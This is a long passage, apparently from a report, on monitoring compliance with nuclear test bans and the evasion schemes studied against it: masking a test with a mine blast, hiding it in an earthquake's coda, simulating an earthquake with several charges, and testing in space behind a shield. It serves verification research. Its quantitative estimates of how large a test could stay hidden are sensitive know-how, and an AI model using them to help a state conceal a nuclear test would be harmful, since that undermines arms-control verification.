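de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, propose measuring gamma rays from the debris inside the vessel. The amount of each fission product per gram of plutonium rises with the yield and falls with the mass of plutonium in the device. Inspectors may not know that mass, how much the vessel weakens the gamma rays, or exactly when the test took place. The researchers therefore simulated 66 million measurements under different conditions and trained a model on 82 ratios between gamma-ray peaks from fission products and from plutonium-239.

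For a limit of 1 kg of TNT equivalent, the model correctly classified more than 95 per cent of simulated tests with yields about 100 grams above or below the limit. A second model estimated the yield itself with an average error of 12.4 per cent. Both models used simulated measurements taken between a month and a year after the test. The simulations assume that debris spreads evenly over the vessel's wall. This may not be true of a real vessel, and nobody has yet shown that the models work as well on one.

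The method needs far more access than xenon monitoring, because the simulated detector stood just 20 cm from the vessel. The host would have to let inspectors into its test site and show them the right vessel. Inspectors could determine the yield from the gamma rays, but not directly whether α rose above zero, so the method would suit a treaty with a small yield limit better than it would suit the American zero-yield standard.

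## Disguising a test as a mine blast

A cavity weakens a test's seismic signal but does not remove it, so a state might also want an innocent explanation for what remains. It could fire the nuclear device at the same time as a large blast at a nearby mine and claim that the signal came from the mine. Analysts call this mine masking, and the National Academy of Sciences ranked it and decoupling as the most serious ways to hide an underground test.

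*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) estimates that mines worldwide use about five million tons of explosive a year, including a few hundred blasts above 1,000 tons and thousands between 100 and 1,000 tons. If these blasts shook the ground as efficiently as a coupled nuclear test, monitors would record hundreds a year above magnitude 4.5 and several an hour between 3 and 3.5. Seismic bulletins actually list about a hundred times fewer.

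### Why mine blasts make weak signals

Miners want to break rock into pieces they can load. Shaking the ground wastes energy and damages nearby buildings, so they use ripple firing: they drill rows of holes, fill them with explosive and fire them in sequence, milliseconds apart. According to the National Research Council, almost all industrial blasts above one ton are ripple-fired, typically in units of less than 100 kg, and the largest last tens of seconds. The P waves from a ripple-fired blast are only about as strong as those from one of its units, but they last longer.

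Khalturin and his colleagues estimated how much signal the miners lose. From chemical and nuclear explosions of known size, they derived an upper limit for the magnitude of an explosion in hard rock:

M = 2.45 + 0.73 log₁₀ W

where W is the charge in tons. Ripple-fired blasts usually fall 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below this limit, which makes their signals about 30 to 100 times weaker. For a 500-ton blast, the limit is 4.4 and the likely magnitude is 2.4 to 2.9. A single well-coupled charge of one to four tons would produce the same magnitude.

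Blasts at some mines shake the ground more. At Tyrnyauz in the Caucasus, an 833-ton blast in 1977 reached magnitude 4.0, only about 0.6 below the limit. Khalturin and colleagues thought that such blasts were uncommon and becoming rarer as mines modernised. *Large Mining Blasts from the Kursk Mining Region, Russia* (Leith, Adushkin and Spivak, 1997) describes the older practice of firing a whole row of holes at once. In one part of a 1994 blast, each row held about 21 tons of explosive. By then the Kursk mines had also begun to fire only a few holes per delay, which shakes the ground less.

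### The bands that ripple firing leaves

Ripple firing also leaves a regular pattern in the frequencies of the signal. Suppose a mine fires 40 equal charges, one every 65 milliseconds. A wave with a period of 65 milliseconds completes exactly one cycle between charges, so the crests from all 40 charges coincide and reinforce one another. The frequency of that wave is

1 / 0.065 s = 15.4 Hz

At half that frequency, 7.7 Hz, the crest from one charge meets the trough from the next and they cancel. For N identical charges separated by a delay τ, the amplitude at frequency f, relative to that of one charge, is

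A(f) = | sin(πNfτ) / sin(πfτ) |

At 15.4 Hz, the 40 charges produce a signal 40 times as large as one charge would. Between 3 and 12 Hz, which covers much of the range that regional stations record, the signal is never more than about 1.7 times as large. The calculation assumes exact timing and identical paths to the station, but it shows why firing the charges at intervals weakens the signal and also makes it recognizable.

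Jarpe, Moran and colleagues examined this pattern at Gold Quarry, an open-pit mine in Nevada that fired two or three blasts of 25 to 150 tons a week. Their study, *Implications of Mining Practices in an Open-Pit Gold Mine* (1996), lists four delays in use there, which would produce bands at these frequencies:

| Delay between charges | First band | Second band |
|---|---|---|
| 35 ms | 28.6 Hz | 57.1 Hz |
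| 50 ms | 20.0 Hz | 40.0 Hz |
| 65 ms | 15.4 Hz | 30.8 Hz |
| 100 ms | 10.0 Hz | 20.0 Hz |

To find the bands, analysts cut a recording into short overlapping windows and calculate the frequencies in each. Bands from ripple firing stay at the same frequencies throughout the recording, whereas earthquakes and single explosions do not produce them. But a station that records nothing above 20 Hz would miss the bands from a 35-millisecond delay. Irregular delays or complicated firing patterns can also blur or erase the bands.

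### How large the biggest blasts are

In the Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1994), the seismologist Paul Richards reported that American mines fired about 30 blasts above 50 tons on a typical working day, including one above 200 tons. He put the number above a kiloton at a few a year, but the National Research Council later put it at several a month and also mentioned blasts above ten kilotons. A 1998 review from the National Academies gives a much lower figure for the largest ripple-fired blast, about 3,600 tonnes over four or five seconds in Wyoming's Powder River Basin.

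Soviet mines fired more of the very large blasts. In 1988 the Lebedinsky iron mine near Kursk set off about 50 blasts of 300 to 1,500 tons each. In rare cases, Soviet engineers also fired blasts of up to 13 kilotons for dams and other excavations.

Few mines regularly produce strong signals. The council searched the CTBTO's 2007 and 2008 bulletin entries for places where events happened only in daylight, since earthquakes are as common at night as during the day. It found six mining regions with events of magnitude 3.5 or more.

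| Region | Events in the bulletin, 2007–2008 | Largest magnitude (mb) |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, United States | 250 | 3.9 |
| Siberia, Russia | 157 | 3.9 |
| South-western Russia, near Kursk | 34 | 3.6 |
| Eastern Australia | 33 | 4.0 |
| Zouirat, Mauritania | 22 | 3.7 |
| Northern Kazakhstan | 12 | 3.5 |

These magnitudes are probably too high because most come from a single station that happened to record a strong signal. The US Geological Survey gave the largest Wyoming event a local magnitude of only 3.2.

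Mines also produce strong signals when they collapse. A collapse at the Solvay mine in Wyoming in 1995 reached magnitude 5.2, and its weak surface waves initially made it look like an explosion. But a cheater could not time a test to an accidental collapse. Seismologists can now also distinguish collapses from explosions, because the surrounding rock moves inwards in a collapse instead of outwards.

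### A kiloton of chemical explosive

Monitors use ripple firing to recognise mine blasts, so they needed to know whether they could recognise a chemical explosion that went off all at once. The Department of Energy tested this on 22 September 1993 in the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Nevada test site. It detonated 1.29 million kg of a commercial blasting agent, based on ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, in a chamber 390 metres down in Rainier Mesa. The chamber was a cylinder about 15 metres across and 5.5 metres high, and the explosion had a yield of about one kiloton.

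The team chose the site because the United States had fired several nuclear devices of similar energy within 500 metres of it. Signals from the chemical and nuclear explosions therefore travelled through nearly the same rock to the same stations, which removed most other reasons for them to differ. About 400 portable seismic stations across the western United States recorded the chemical explosion, along with the permanent networks.

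The chemical explosion gave the stronger signal. *Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network* reports a magnitude of 4.16, which corresponds to a nuclear explosion of about 2.3 kt. Otherwise the recordings were very similar between 0.5 and 5 Hz. The chemical explosion had relatively less energy below that range and more above it, but the nuclear explosions also varied among themselves, so the type of explosive may not have caused these differences. Comparisons of P and S waves also put the chemical explosion among the nuclear ones.

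Seismology alone therefore may not reveal whether a contained, single-fired explosion was chemical or nuclear. William Hannon of the Livermore laboratory concluded that monitors recognise mine blasts by how miners fire them and how close the charges are to the surface, not by the explosive's chemistry. However, instruments close to the explosion recorded an electromagnetic signal that began and rose at different times from those of nuclear tests. Hannon suggested taking such measurements at large announced blasts, but this would require the host's permission.

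The similarity also helps monitors, who can fire contained chemical charges in regions without past nuclear tests to learn what a nuclear explosion there would look like.

### How large a test a blast could hide

A. T. Smith of Livermore combined recordings of mine blasts with recordings of single explosions. He concluded in 1993 that a deep single explosion could stay hidden only if it made up no more than about 10 per cent of the total explosive. The National Academy of Sciences adopted this limit in 2002. It also reasoned that a masked test would have to be somewhat smaller than the biggest chemical explosions, and therefore no larger than about magnitude 3.5. The Academy equated that magnitude with about 100 tons for a coupled test in hard rock.

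The National Research Council's 2012 report gives two different limits on the size of a test that a mine blast could hide. One passage equates a magnitude 3.9 mine blast with a coupled nuclear explosion of roughly 200 to 600 tons and sets the limit at a tenth of that, or 20 to 60 tons. In the summary, the limit is "a few hundred tons" or less, apparently a tenth of the explosive that the largest mines actually use.

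The lower limit is more plausible. If ripple firing lowers a blast's magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units, a single coupled charge with less than 1 per cent of the explosive would match it. A coupled 300-ton test in rock that transmits waves well would register about magnitude 3.9, as much as the largest Wyoming blast, so setting it off during such a blast would double the signal and fail to hide the test.

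A state that wanted to test a 1-kiloton device would therefore need a cavity too. With a decoupling factor of 70, the explosion would look like one of about 15 tons, which is within even the lower limit. But the state would still have to dig the cavity and contain the gas. The largest blasts take place in surface mines, while operators of underground mines rarely fire more than 10 tons at once because they could damage their own tunnels. The council therefore expects that a cheater would need both a large surface mine and deep workings, possibly involving thousands of people, in an area that already attracts monitors' attention.

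Jarpe and colleagues tested the combined scheme with real recordings. They took the signal of the 1993 explosion recorded at a station 85 km away, divided it by 100 to imitate a decoupled one-kiloton explosion, and added it to recordings of Gold Quarry blasts. They then applied two automatic methods for detecting the bands that ripple firing produces.

| Method | Blasts first classed as ripple-fired | Flagged after adding the simulated test |
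|---|---|---|
| Hedlin and colleagues | 70 of 70 | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| Wüster | 39 of 45 | 16 of 39 (41%) |

The team concluded that the methods could generally spot the combination, but by its own figures each method missed more than half of the simulated tests. Wüster's method had also rejected six genuine ripple-fired blasts. At two or three blasts a week, that error rate would produce about 14 to 21 false alarms a year from this one mine.

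However, the simulated test may have been too weak. Dividing the 1993 signal by 100 should give a magnitude of about 2.2, but adding it to a blast of magnitude 1.64 raised the combined magnitude only to 1.70. A stronger signal would probably have been easier to spot.

The same two methods misclassified about 10 per cent of events when used to separate mine blasts from earthquakes, which is a much easier task. Modern machine-learning classifiers need the same scrutiny, because a low error rate at telling blasts from earthquakes would not show how often they could find a small nuclear test inside a blast.

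### What monitors can check

A mine that produces frequent signals gives monitors many examples of its normal behaviour, and they can use waveform correlation to compare a new blast with earlier ones from the same pit. They can also compare the timing. In the first half of 1992, the Lebedinsky mine fired most of its large blasts on alternate Thursdays, nearly always at 12:00 or 12:30. A blast at an unusual hour or with an unusually sharp first pulse would stand out.

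The size of a mine blast's charge is a poor guide to its seismic signal. At Gold Quarry, Jarpe's team found no correlation between total charge and magnitude. Even a monitor who knew how much explosive the mine had used could not predict the signal from it, and so could not attribute any excess to a hidden test.

Monitors might also estimate how much of an explosion took place underground by comparing its sound with its seismic waves. Surface blasts send low-frequency sound through the air, while a deeply buried, well-contained explosion sends much less. Commercial satellites can show whether a large open pit exists, since such pits take years to develop.

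The National Academy of Sciences also recommended seismic stations close to mining regions. With a high enough sampling rate, these stations can distinguish single explosions from ripple-fired ones. Portable instruments at the mine can provide exact firing times for comparison with distant recordings. A Department of Energy working group estimated, in a summary published by the National Academies, that one or two people could run these instruments.

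Under the CTBT, states may voluntarily notify the CTBTO of any chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more fired as a single blast. Once the treaty is in force, they may also report yearly on their other blasts above that size. The United States already publishes a list of mine blasts that seismometers detect, and Russia and China have provided information about some very large ones. But the threshold is too high to cover the most worrying case, in which a decoupled one-kiloton test looks like a single charge of about 15 tons. A mine could fire a charge that size without notifying anyone.

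### A mine that fires its charges all at once

Jarpe and his colleagues thought a state determined to cheat would avoid ripple firing. It would open a mine in a remote area and routinely fire its charges almost simultaneously. If the blasts aroused suspicion, inspectors would find a genuine mine. Once the mine had a good reputation, the state could occasionally substitute a decoupled nuclear test for a normal blast. Monitors could not identify the test by its lack of bands, because the mine's ordinary blasts would lack them too.

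The 1993 experiment supports this argument by showing how closely a single chemical explosion can resemble a nuclear one. Legitimate mines also have accidents that set off many charges at once. The working group estimated that this happens in about one in every 20 heavily instrumented blasts, so a state could explain away an odd signal as a misfire. The National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that if a state claimed to have fired a single chemical charge, other states might struggle to check the claim or win support for an inspection. If the treaty were in force, an inspection would need votes from 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council.

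Jarpe's team thought this scheme might hide 10 kt or more, but it would need a suitable cavity. A cavity that large would be extremely difficult to build in hard rock, and a salt mine would have no reason to fire large charges. The disguise is also less convincing than it was in the 1990s, when whole-row firing was still normal at some Russian mines. As ripple firing spreads, a mine that doesn't use it looks stranger. The Academy expected very large single-fired blasts to attract suspicion because they are rare. Smaller ones would attract less, so the scheme is most credible for a decoupled test of around a kiloton.

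In 2012 the National Research Council still considered mine masking one of only two evasion methods, besides testing below the detection threshold, that merited serious discussion. It judged that the scheme had become harder to carry out because monitors watched mining regions more closely and better understood the scheme's limits. For mines that remain a concern, the Academy had suggested infrasound sensors, radionuclide equipment and site visits, which neighbouring states could arrange by mutual agreement.

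## Hiding a test in an earthquake's signals

Earthquakes are often far stronger than the largest mine blasts, which reach only about magnitude 4. Analysts have studied two ways a state might use earthquakes to hide a test. It could wait for a natural earthquake and fire its device while the ground was still shaking, or it could fire several devices in quick succession so that their combined signal resembled an earthquake's. In 2012 the National Research Council thought neither scheme was likely to succeed. Researchers at Los Alamos have since shown that earthquakes can hide very small explosions, at least from a single group of sensors.

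### Waiting for an earthquake

After an earthquake's first waves reach a station, echoes and scattered waves keep the ground moving for several minutes. Seismologists call this fading motion the coda. If an explosion's P waves arrive during the coda, a monitor may miss them.

*Short-Period Earthquake Coda Shape as a Function of Geology and System Response*, a 1976 report from the contractor Teledyne Geotech, lists discussions of the scheme going back to 1971. Stephen Lukasik, who headed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, described it to a congressional committee that October, and Blandford, Cohen and Husted wrote a study of it the same year. The 1976 report does not credit anyone with the original idea.

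The report also describes a 1973 experiment in which Filson, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, added explosion signals to recordings of earthquakes in the Kuril Islands, as if someone had fired a device every 20 seconds. When the explosions were half a magnitude unit smaller than the earthquake, the detection program typically missed them for the first 100 seconds. To stay hidden four minutes after the earthquake's first waves, an explosion had to be about a full unit smaller.

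Filson's result implies that hiding a coupled 1 kt explosion of magnitude 4.45 for 100 seconds would require an earthquake of about magnitude 4.95. Roughly two earthquakes a day reach that size worldwide. If they were spread evenly over the Earth, one would occur within 250 km of a given test site about every three years. The wait would be shorter in an earthquake zone and much longer in a region with few earthquakes.

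The earthquake has to be nearby because the two sets of waves must overlap at every station. Suppose it is 250 km from the test site, and the tester fires when the earthquake's P waves reach the site, about 40 seconds after the earthquake began. At a station beyond the test site, in line with the site and the earthquake, both signals arrive together. At a station in the opposite direction, beyond the earthquake, the explosion's waves arrive about 80 seconds after the earthquake's, because they started 40 seconds later and had an extra 250 km to travel. If the earthquake were 500 km from the test site, that delay would be nearly three minutes. *Seismological evasion*, a 1985 technical report on the scheme, concludes that a tester would have to keep the explosion considerably smaller than the earthquake, because the explosion's signal would reach some stations late in the earthquake's coda.

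Sykes and Evernden (1982), two seismologists who supported a ban, set out what else a tester would need in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The device would have to stay ready to fire at all times, possibly for years, because nobody can predict earthquakes. Once the earthquake's waves arrived, the tester would have at most 100 seconds to estimate their peak strength and how fast they would fade, and then fire. The tester would also have to know the size of the explosion's P waves to within 0.1 magnitude units, or about 26 per cent. Sterling's signal had exceeded the advance calculation by about 0.25 magnitude units.

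A tester who managed all this would still run a large risk. In the 1985 report, the evader succeeds if the chance of detection at three or more stations is below 10 per cent, and the monitor succeeds if it is 90 per cent. If five stations each have an independent 25 per cent chance of detecting the explosion, the chance that at least three detect it is about 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 76 per cent. Sykes and Evernden similarly expected that one station would probably detect the test, although three probably would not. Analysts could not reliably locate the explosion from one detection, but it could prompt them to search the other stations' recordings.

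### How monitors recover a buried signal

The National Research Council gives three ways to separate a small explosion from a large earthquake. The simplest is to filter out the low frequencies. According to Sykes and Evernden, the fault that breaks in an earthquake is 3 to 20 times longer than the radius of the zone that a comparable explosion shatters, and the break takes 6 to 40 times as long to form. The earthquake therefore sends out relatively more low-frequency energy. If the earthquake is far away, the rock also absorbs much of its high-frequency energy before the waves reach the station.

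Analysts can also aim an array at the suspected test site, which partly cancels the earthquake's waves if they arrive from another direction or at another speed. Third, they can use the stations closest to the site, where the explosion's waves are strongest relative to the earthquake's.

The coda also has lulls. *Short-Period Earthquake Coda Shape* found that, after the first minute or two, the quietest ten-second stretches were typically 0.3 magnitude units below the peaks, or about half as strong. A monitor might detect an explosion whose signal arrived during a lull, and the tester could not know in advance when lulls would occur at each station.

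Another countermeasure uses the Earth's core, which bends P waves so that few reach a band of the surface more than about 11,000 km from an earthquake. Blandford, Sweetser and Cohen (1975), in *Hide-in-Earthquake Countermeasures using Earthquake P Shadow Zone and Explosion PKP Caustic Zone*, proposed looking for explosions from stations in that band, where the earthquake's coda is weaker. The core also focuses waves at about 16,000 km, so a station at that distance from the test site would receive an unusually strong signal. A station could benefit from both effects only if the earthquake and the test site were thousands of kilometres apart.

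Sykes and Evernden thought that in the Soviet Union, only Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands had enough earthquakes for a tester to use a local one, and stations in Japan and the Aleutian Islands could watch both areas closely. A tester elsewhere in the country would have had to use a distant earthquake.

All these methods work less well when the earthquake is small and near the test site. Such an earthquake also produces high frequencies, its waves may reach an array from nearly the same direction as the explosion's, and the closest stations record both events strongly.

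### The Los Alamos experiment

Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, tested the council's conclusion with correlation detectors, which search a recording for a close match to an earlier event. Few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so the team had to create its own examples. Carmichael thought there were too many unknowns about the high-frequency signals of small explosions to simulate them accurately, so the team used real recordings from Nevada:

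1. It took the signals of past explosions at the Nevada test site, as recorded by NVAR, an IMS array in the same state.
2. It scaled these signals down to many different sizes to imitate smaller explosions at the same place.
3. It added the scaled signals to the array's ordinary recordings at moments when waves from earthquakes were arriving.
4. It ran the detector and counted how many of the added signals it found.
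5. For comparison, it repeated the test with stretches of recording that contained no known earthquakes.

The recordings came from two separate months in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025). Without an earthquake, the detector found 97 per cent of the signals that represented a shallow explosion of 1.7 tons. When an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 km of the explosion, the detection rate fell to 37 per cent. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that overlapping signals also reduced detection of natural events in earthquake swarms and other repeating sequences, from 92 to 16 per cent. Carmichael concluded that seismologists may be missing many of the small earthquakes in swarms and aftershock sequences.

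The formula for the correlation coefficient helps to explain the drop. A correlation detector treats every signal that differs from its template as noise, as *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) explains, and relies on that noise cancelling out. But the formula also divides by the overall strength of the recording, which an earthquake increases. If the other waves do not resemble the template at all, the coefficient for a buried copy of it is about

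C = 1 / √[ 1 + (n/s)² ]

where n/s is the strength of the other waves relative to the explosion's. When the two are equally strong, C is 0.71. When the other waves are five times as strong, it falls to 0.20, although the explosion's signal has not changed. The detector is then more likely to miss it. Waves from a nearby earthquake may also partly resemble the template, which makes a false match more likely and may force analysts to set the detector's threshold higher.

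The experiment shows that the council's conclusion was too sweeping. The council had considered small explosions hidden in large earthquakes and recorded by a whole network. Carmichael's team showed that ordinary nearby earthquakes can greatly weaken even a very sensitive detector at one array. Published detection thresholds that allow only for normal background noise are therefore too low for the minutes after a local earthquake. This could matter in North Korea, where newer instruments have revealed more small earthquakes near the test site than seismologists had known about.

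The result also weakens the objection that a tester would have to wait for years, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. By the same rough calculation as for the 1 kt test, an earthquake large enough to hide a 1.7-ton explosion would occur within 250 km about every two days. The tester would still have to react quickly. An earthquake's P waves take about 40 seconds to travel 250 km, so a tester without instruments closer to the earthquake would have about a minute of the 100 seconds left.

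But 1.7 tons is about a three-hundredth of the CTBTO's stated worldwide threshold of 500 tons. In most places, a state wouldn't need an earthquake to hide such a small test from seismic monitors. The Nevada detector could find it only because it had a nearby array and templates from the same site. The result matters more if the state also tests in a cavity. With a decoupling factor of 70, a fully decoupled test of about 120 tons would look like a coupled one of 1.7 tons. With a factor of 40, the council's suggested maximum for hard rock, the figure is about 70 tons.

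The laboratory says a test could be hidden this way only if the explosion were so small that just one array could detect it, and if no radioactive gas escaped. Even then, the 37 per cent chance of detection is far above the 10 per cent that the 1985 report allowed an evader. If a state carried out three such tests and the chances were independent, the array would miss all three only about a quarter of the time. Carmichael thinks an earthquake is unlikely to hide a test completely, because monitors also look for other evidence, such as radioactive material in the air. He means the method to be used to calculate how much an earthquake lowers the chance of seismic detection, so that monitors can combine the result with that evidence.

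### Imitating an earthquake with several charges

In its 2012 report, the National Research Council dates the idea of a simulated earthquake to about 40 years earlier, but doesn't name who proposed it. In the early 1970s, seismologists still identified explosions mainly by their low Ms, measured from 20-second surface waves, relative to their mb, measured from one-second P waves. A cheater would therefore want to increase Ms without increasing mb.

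Several charges fired over a few seconds might do this. The gaps between the charges are short compared with the period of a 20-second surface wave, so their surface waves nearly coincide and add up. Their P waves arrive one after another, so an analyst who measured only the first cycle would measure only the first charge. For four equal charges 1.5 seconds apart, the formula for ripple firing in the previous section gives surface waves about 3.5 times as large as one charge would produce. Ms would rise by about half a unit, while mb would stay the same.

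The trick depends on that narrow measurement. If analysts measure the P waves over several cycles, they include the later charges and the event looks like an explosion again. Digital instruments now record a broad range of periods, and a sequence designed to resemble an earthquake at two of them would not resemble one at others. The waves also overlap differently at different distances, so analysts with data from well-spaced stations would be hard to fool. Each extra charge also makes the event easier to detect and produces more radioactive gas.

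A more basic difficulty is that every charge pushes the rock outwards. Seismologists describe a source with a moment tensor, which *Source-Type Analysis for Seismic Event Classification* defines as a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix that represents three pairs of opposing forces at right angles to one another. With the axes lined up with those forces, and leaving out the size of the event, the numbers on the diagonal are

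- 1, 1, 1 for an ideal explosion, which pushes outwards in all three directions
- −1, −1, −1 for an ideal collapse, which pulls inwards
- 1, 0, −1 for an ideal earthquake, which pushes outwards along one axis and pulls inwards along another.

The three numbers add up to 3 for the explosion and 0 for the earthquake. Firing more explosions adds more positive numbers, so the total cannot fall to zero, whatever their timing. For the same reason, the ground still moves upwards first at every station. Extra explosions also increase the P and S waves together, so they do not lower the P/S ratio to that of an earthquake.

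Many American tests in Nevada, especially those in hard rock, produced Love waves, which shake the surface from side to side and are strong in shallow earthquakes. Seismologists had believed that explosions could not produce them. Sykes and Evernden write that this finding left seismologists unable to guarantee that they could identify explosions, and helped to thwart President Kennedy's attempt at a comprehensive test ban in 1963. The explosions had released stress already stored in the rock, which added the waves of a small earthquake to their own. This effect has never been known to reverse the first movement of the P waves.

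On 26 October 1963 the United States fired a 12 kt device called Shoal to compare explosions with earthquakes. The test, part of the Vela Uniform research programme, took place 369 metres down in granite in Nevada's Sand Springs Range, which the planners chose because earthquakes occurred there. The explosion's waves crossed much the same crust as those from earlier earthquakes, so differences between the signals were more likely to come from the sources themselves. Shoal was a single explosion, so it did not test whether several charges could imitate an earthquake.

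### A statistical test for explosions

Stored stress and uneven rock make the moment tensors of real explosions differ from the ideal pattern, and seismologists can estimate the tensors only imperfectly. A classifier therefore has to allow for scatter. *Improved classification of explosive moment tensors using elliptical distribution functions* (Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge, 2024) presents a method that does this. A moment tensor has six independent numbers, and once the size of the event is removed, it corresponds to a point on a sphere in six dimensions. Known explosions form one cloud of points on this sphere and known earthquakes another. The method describes each cloud with a distribution that can spread further in some directions than in others, then calculates which cloud a new event more probably belongs to.

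The method correctly classified 99 per cent of explosions and 98 per cent of earthquakes among events from the western United States. EarthSky (2024) reports that the previous success rate for the same 140 explosions was 82 per cent, so missed explosions fell from about 25 to one or two. The method also identified all six North Korean tests. Hoggard describes it as more or less fast enough for real-time monitoring, and it needs only standard seismic data.

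The error rate for earthquakes is harder to tolerate because earthquakes are so common. About 7,700 seismic events a year exceed magnitude 4. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them, it would produce about 150 false alarms. Sykes and Evernden note that more than 90 per cent of earthquakes occur under the oceans or more than 30 km down, so location and depth could reduce the false alarms to about 15 a year. *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge) presents the method mainly as a way to screen out events that are clearly not explosions, since analysts have time to examine only some events thoroughly.

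The high success rate is encouraging for monitors who worry about simulated earthquakes, although it comes from ordinary tests rather than explosions designed to deceive. The classifier would help much less with a test hidden in a real earthquake's coda, because seismologists would first have to separate the two signals, usually at several stations, well enough to estimate the explosion's moment tensor.

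## Testing at high altitude or in space

Unlike the schemes described so far, which try to weaken or disguise an explosion's seismic waves, a device fired far above the Earth produces no useful seismic waves. In 1958 nobody had a working system for monitoring such tests. The experts in Geneva discussed explosions above 30 to 50 km only in theory, according to Scoville. Herter noted in *Letter From Herter to Killian* that they had recommended no specific techniques for detecting them. In March 1961, Fisk reported for a government panel, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, that the United States still had essentially no means of detecting tests at these heights and would miss even megaton explosions at extreme altitudes.

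### How far the X-rays reach

In the lower atmosphere, the air around a nuclear explosion absorbs its X-rays and becomes a fireball. Time's *Nuclear Tests Sentries in Orbit* (October 1963) explains that an explosion in a vacuum gives off little visible light and releases most of its energy as X-rays. These X-rays travel freely through space but cannot penetrate the Earth's atmosphere, so an X-ray detector has to be in orbit.

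The X-rays spread out evenly over an ever larger sphere. If an explosion releases energy E, and a fraction f of it leaves as X-rays, the energy reaching each square metre at distance R is

F = f E / (4πR²)

A kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules. If 70 per cent of it leaves as X-rays, then at 100,000 km, or 10⁸ metres,

F = 0.7 × 4.2 × 10¹² / (4π × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ joules per square metre

The X-rays deliver only as much energy as full sunlight does in less than 20 nanoseconds. But they arrive within about a millionth of a second, and for that instant they are roughly 200,000 times as intense as the X-rays from a strong solar flare.

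At ten times the distance, the X-ray energy per square metre is 100 times smaller. A given detector's range therefore grows only with the square root of the yield, so it can detect an explosion ten times as powerful from about three times as far away. A cheater could try to avoid detection by testing very far from Earth. The Moon or the Sun might also block the X-rays, or a shield around the device might absorb them.

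### What the advisers concluded

At the State Department's request, President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, set up a Panel on High Altitude Detection. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky chaired it, with 12 other scientists and engineers as members, according to a White House record in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. While the panel was at work, the Livermore laboratory was told to plan how to fire a weapon in outer space and measure the results (ICAAD holds an account of the order). This in effect gave the weapons designers the role of a state trying to hide a test.

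The panel's first report, in March 1959, covered distances from 100,000 to 300 million km and concluded that hiding large tests there would be very costly. A working group then examined the region between 50 and 100,000 km. Panofsky (1959), in *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian*, reported that ground stations could detect even small unshielded explosions there with high confidence, from the direct light and from the glow that X-rays cause in the upper atmosphere. The group thought a cheater would find the light hard to hide but might hide the X-rays, so it wanted monitors to confirm a detection by some other effect, such as radar reflections.

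British, American and Soviet scientists took up the subject in Geneva that summer and agreed on a report in less than three weeks. They recommended instruments on the ground and, for the future, five or six satellites about 29,000 km up, each weighing several thousand pounds (Time 1959). They also discussed, but did not explicitly recommend, satellites orbiting the Sun, which might detect tests behind the Moon.

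Two reviews later that year found weaknesses in the proposed system. A joint British and American group, in a report published by the State Department, found that the system would miss shielded explosions of hundreds of kilotons a few tens of millions of kilometres away. The group thought a cheater might prefer such a test to one in a large underground cavity, depending on the cost.

The Pentagon went further and opposed any immediate ban on tests at very high altitude. *Letter From Gates to Dillon* enclosed a study that counted a detection as reliable only if at least two independent techniques recorded it. By that standard, ground stations and Earth satellites might detect a 1-megaton explosion at 100,000 km, and possibly at a million km, but a 1-kiloton explosion only out to 10,000 km. Much beyond the Moon, only the X-rays would be detectable. The study also suggested that a cheater could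 wait for a solar X-ray burst and test during it, much as one might hide an underground test in an earthquake. A solar burst lasts longer than the pulse from a bomb, but nobody had yet shown that monitors could always tell the two apart.

Fisk's panel, which included Panofsky, estimated in 1961 what a satellite system could detect four years after work on it began.

| Yield | Range without a shield | Range with a shield of 45 to 90 kg |
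|---|---|---|
| 100 kt | 60 million km | 1 million km |
| 1 megaton | 200 million km | 3 million km |

A fairly light shield thus cut the range by a factor of about 60. If X-rays set the limit in both cases, the shield would have to stop all but about 1/3,600 of them. These figures were very uncertain. The Pentagon's study had put the X-ray range for a shielded megaton device at about 100 million km, while Fisk's panel assumed a system that traded some sensitivity for simplicity and reliability. The panel also saw possible countermeasures. Satellites orbiting the Sun would force a cheater to use a shield weighing several thousand pounds, and a shield might emit a detectable radio signal.

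Distance and shielding helped a cheater hide the explosion, but the rocket launch was harder to hide. American intelligence could detect major Soviet space launches with high probability, though it could not tell what was on board. Fisk mentioned inspections before launch, but inspectors might have to take the spacecraft apart to find a bomb.

A space test would also be slow and expensive. The panel estimated that preparing for a test 1 to 10 million km away would cost about $100 million, and each further launch $10–12 million. By comparison, a 50 kt test in an underground cavity would cost roughly $7 million if the cavity were used for three tests. An unshielded test might have to take place 100 million km away, and a spacecraft averaging 10 km per second would take nearly four months to get there. The panel expected space testing to double the length of a weapons programme, after two to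 four years of initial development. Testers could take fewer measurements in space than underground, but enough to develop weapons.

### The Vela satellites

The United States had begun work on detection satellites in 1959, as part of the same Vela programme that later ran the underground experiments. It launched the first pair on 16 October 1963. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) describes how a small rocket motor moved each satellite into a circular orbit about 60,000 miles (97,000 km) up. The satellites orbited on opposite sides of the Earth, so the planet could not block both satellites' view of an explosion.

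Each satellite carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. Time reported that the X-ray detectors could pick up an explosion 200 million miles (320 million km) away, but did not specify the explosion's yield. By Fisk's estimates, an unshielded explosion would have to be about 2.5 megatons to be detected at that distance.

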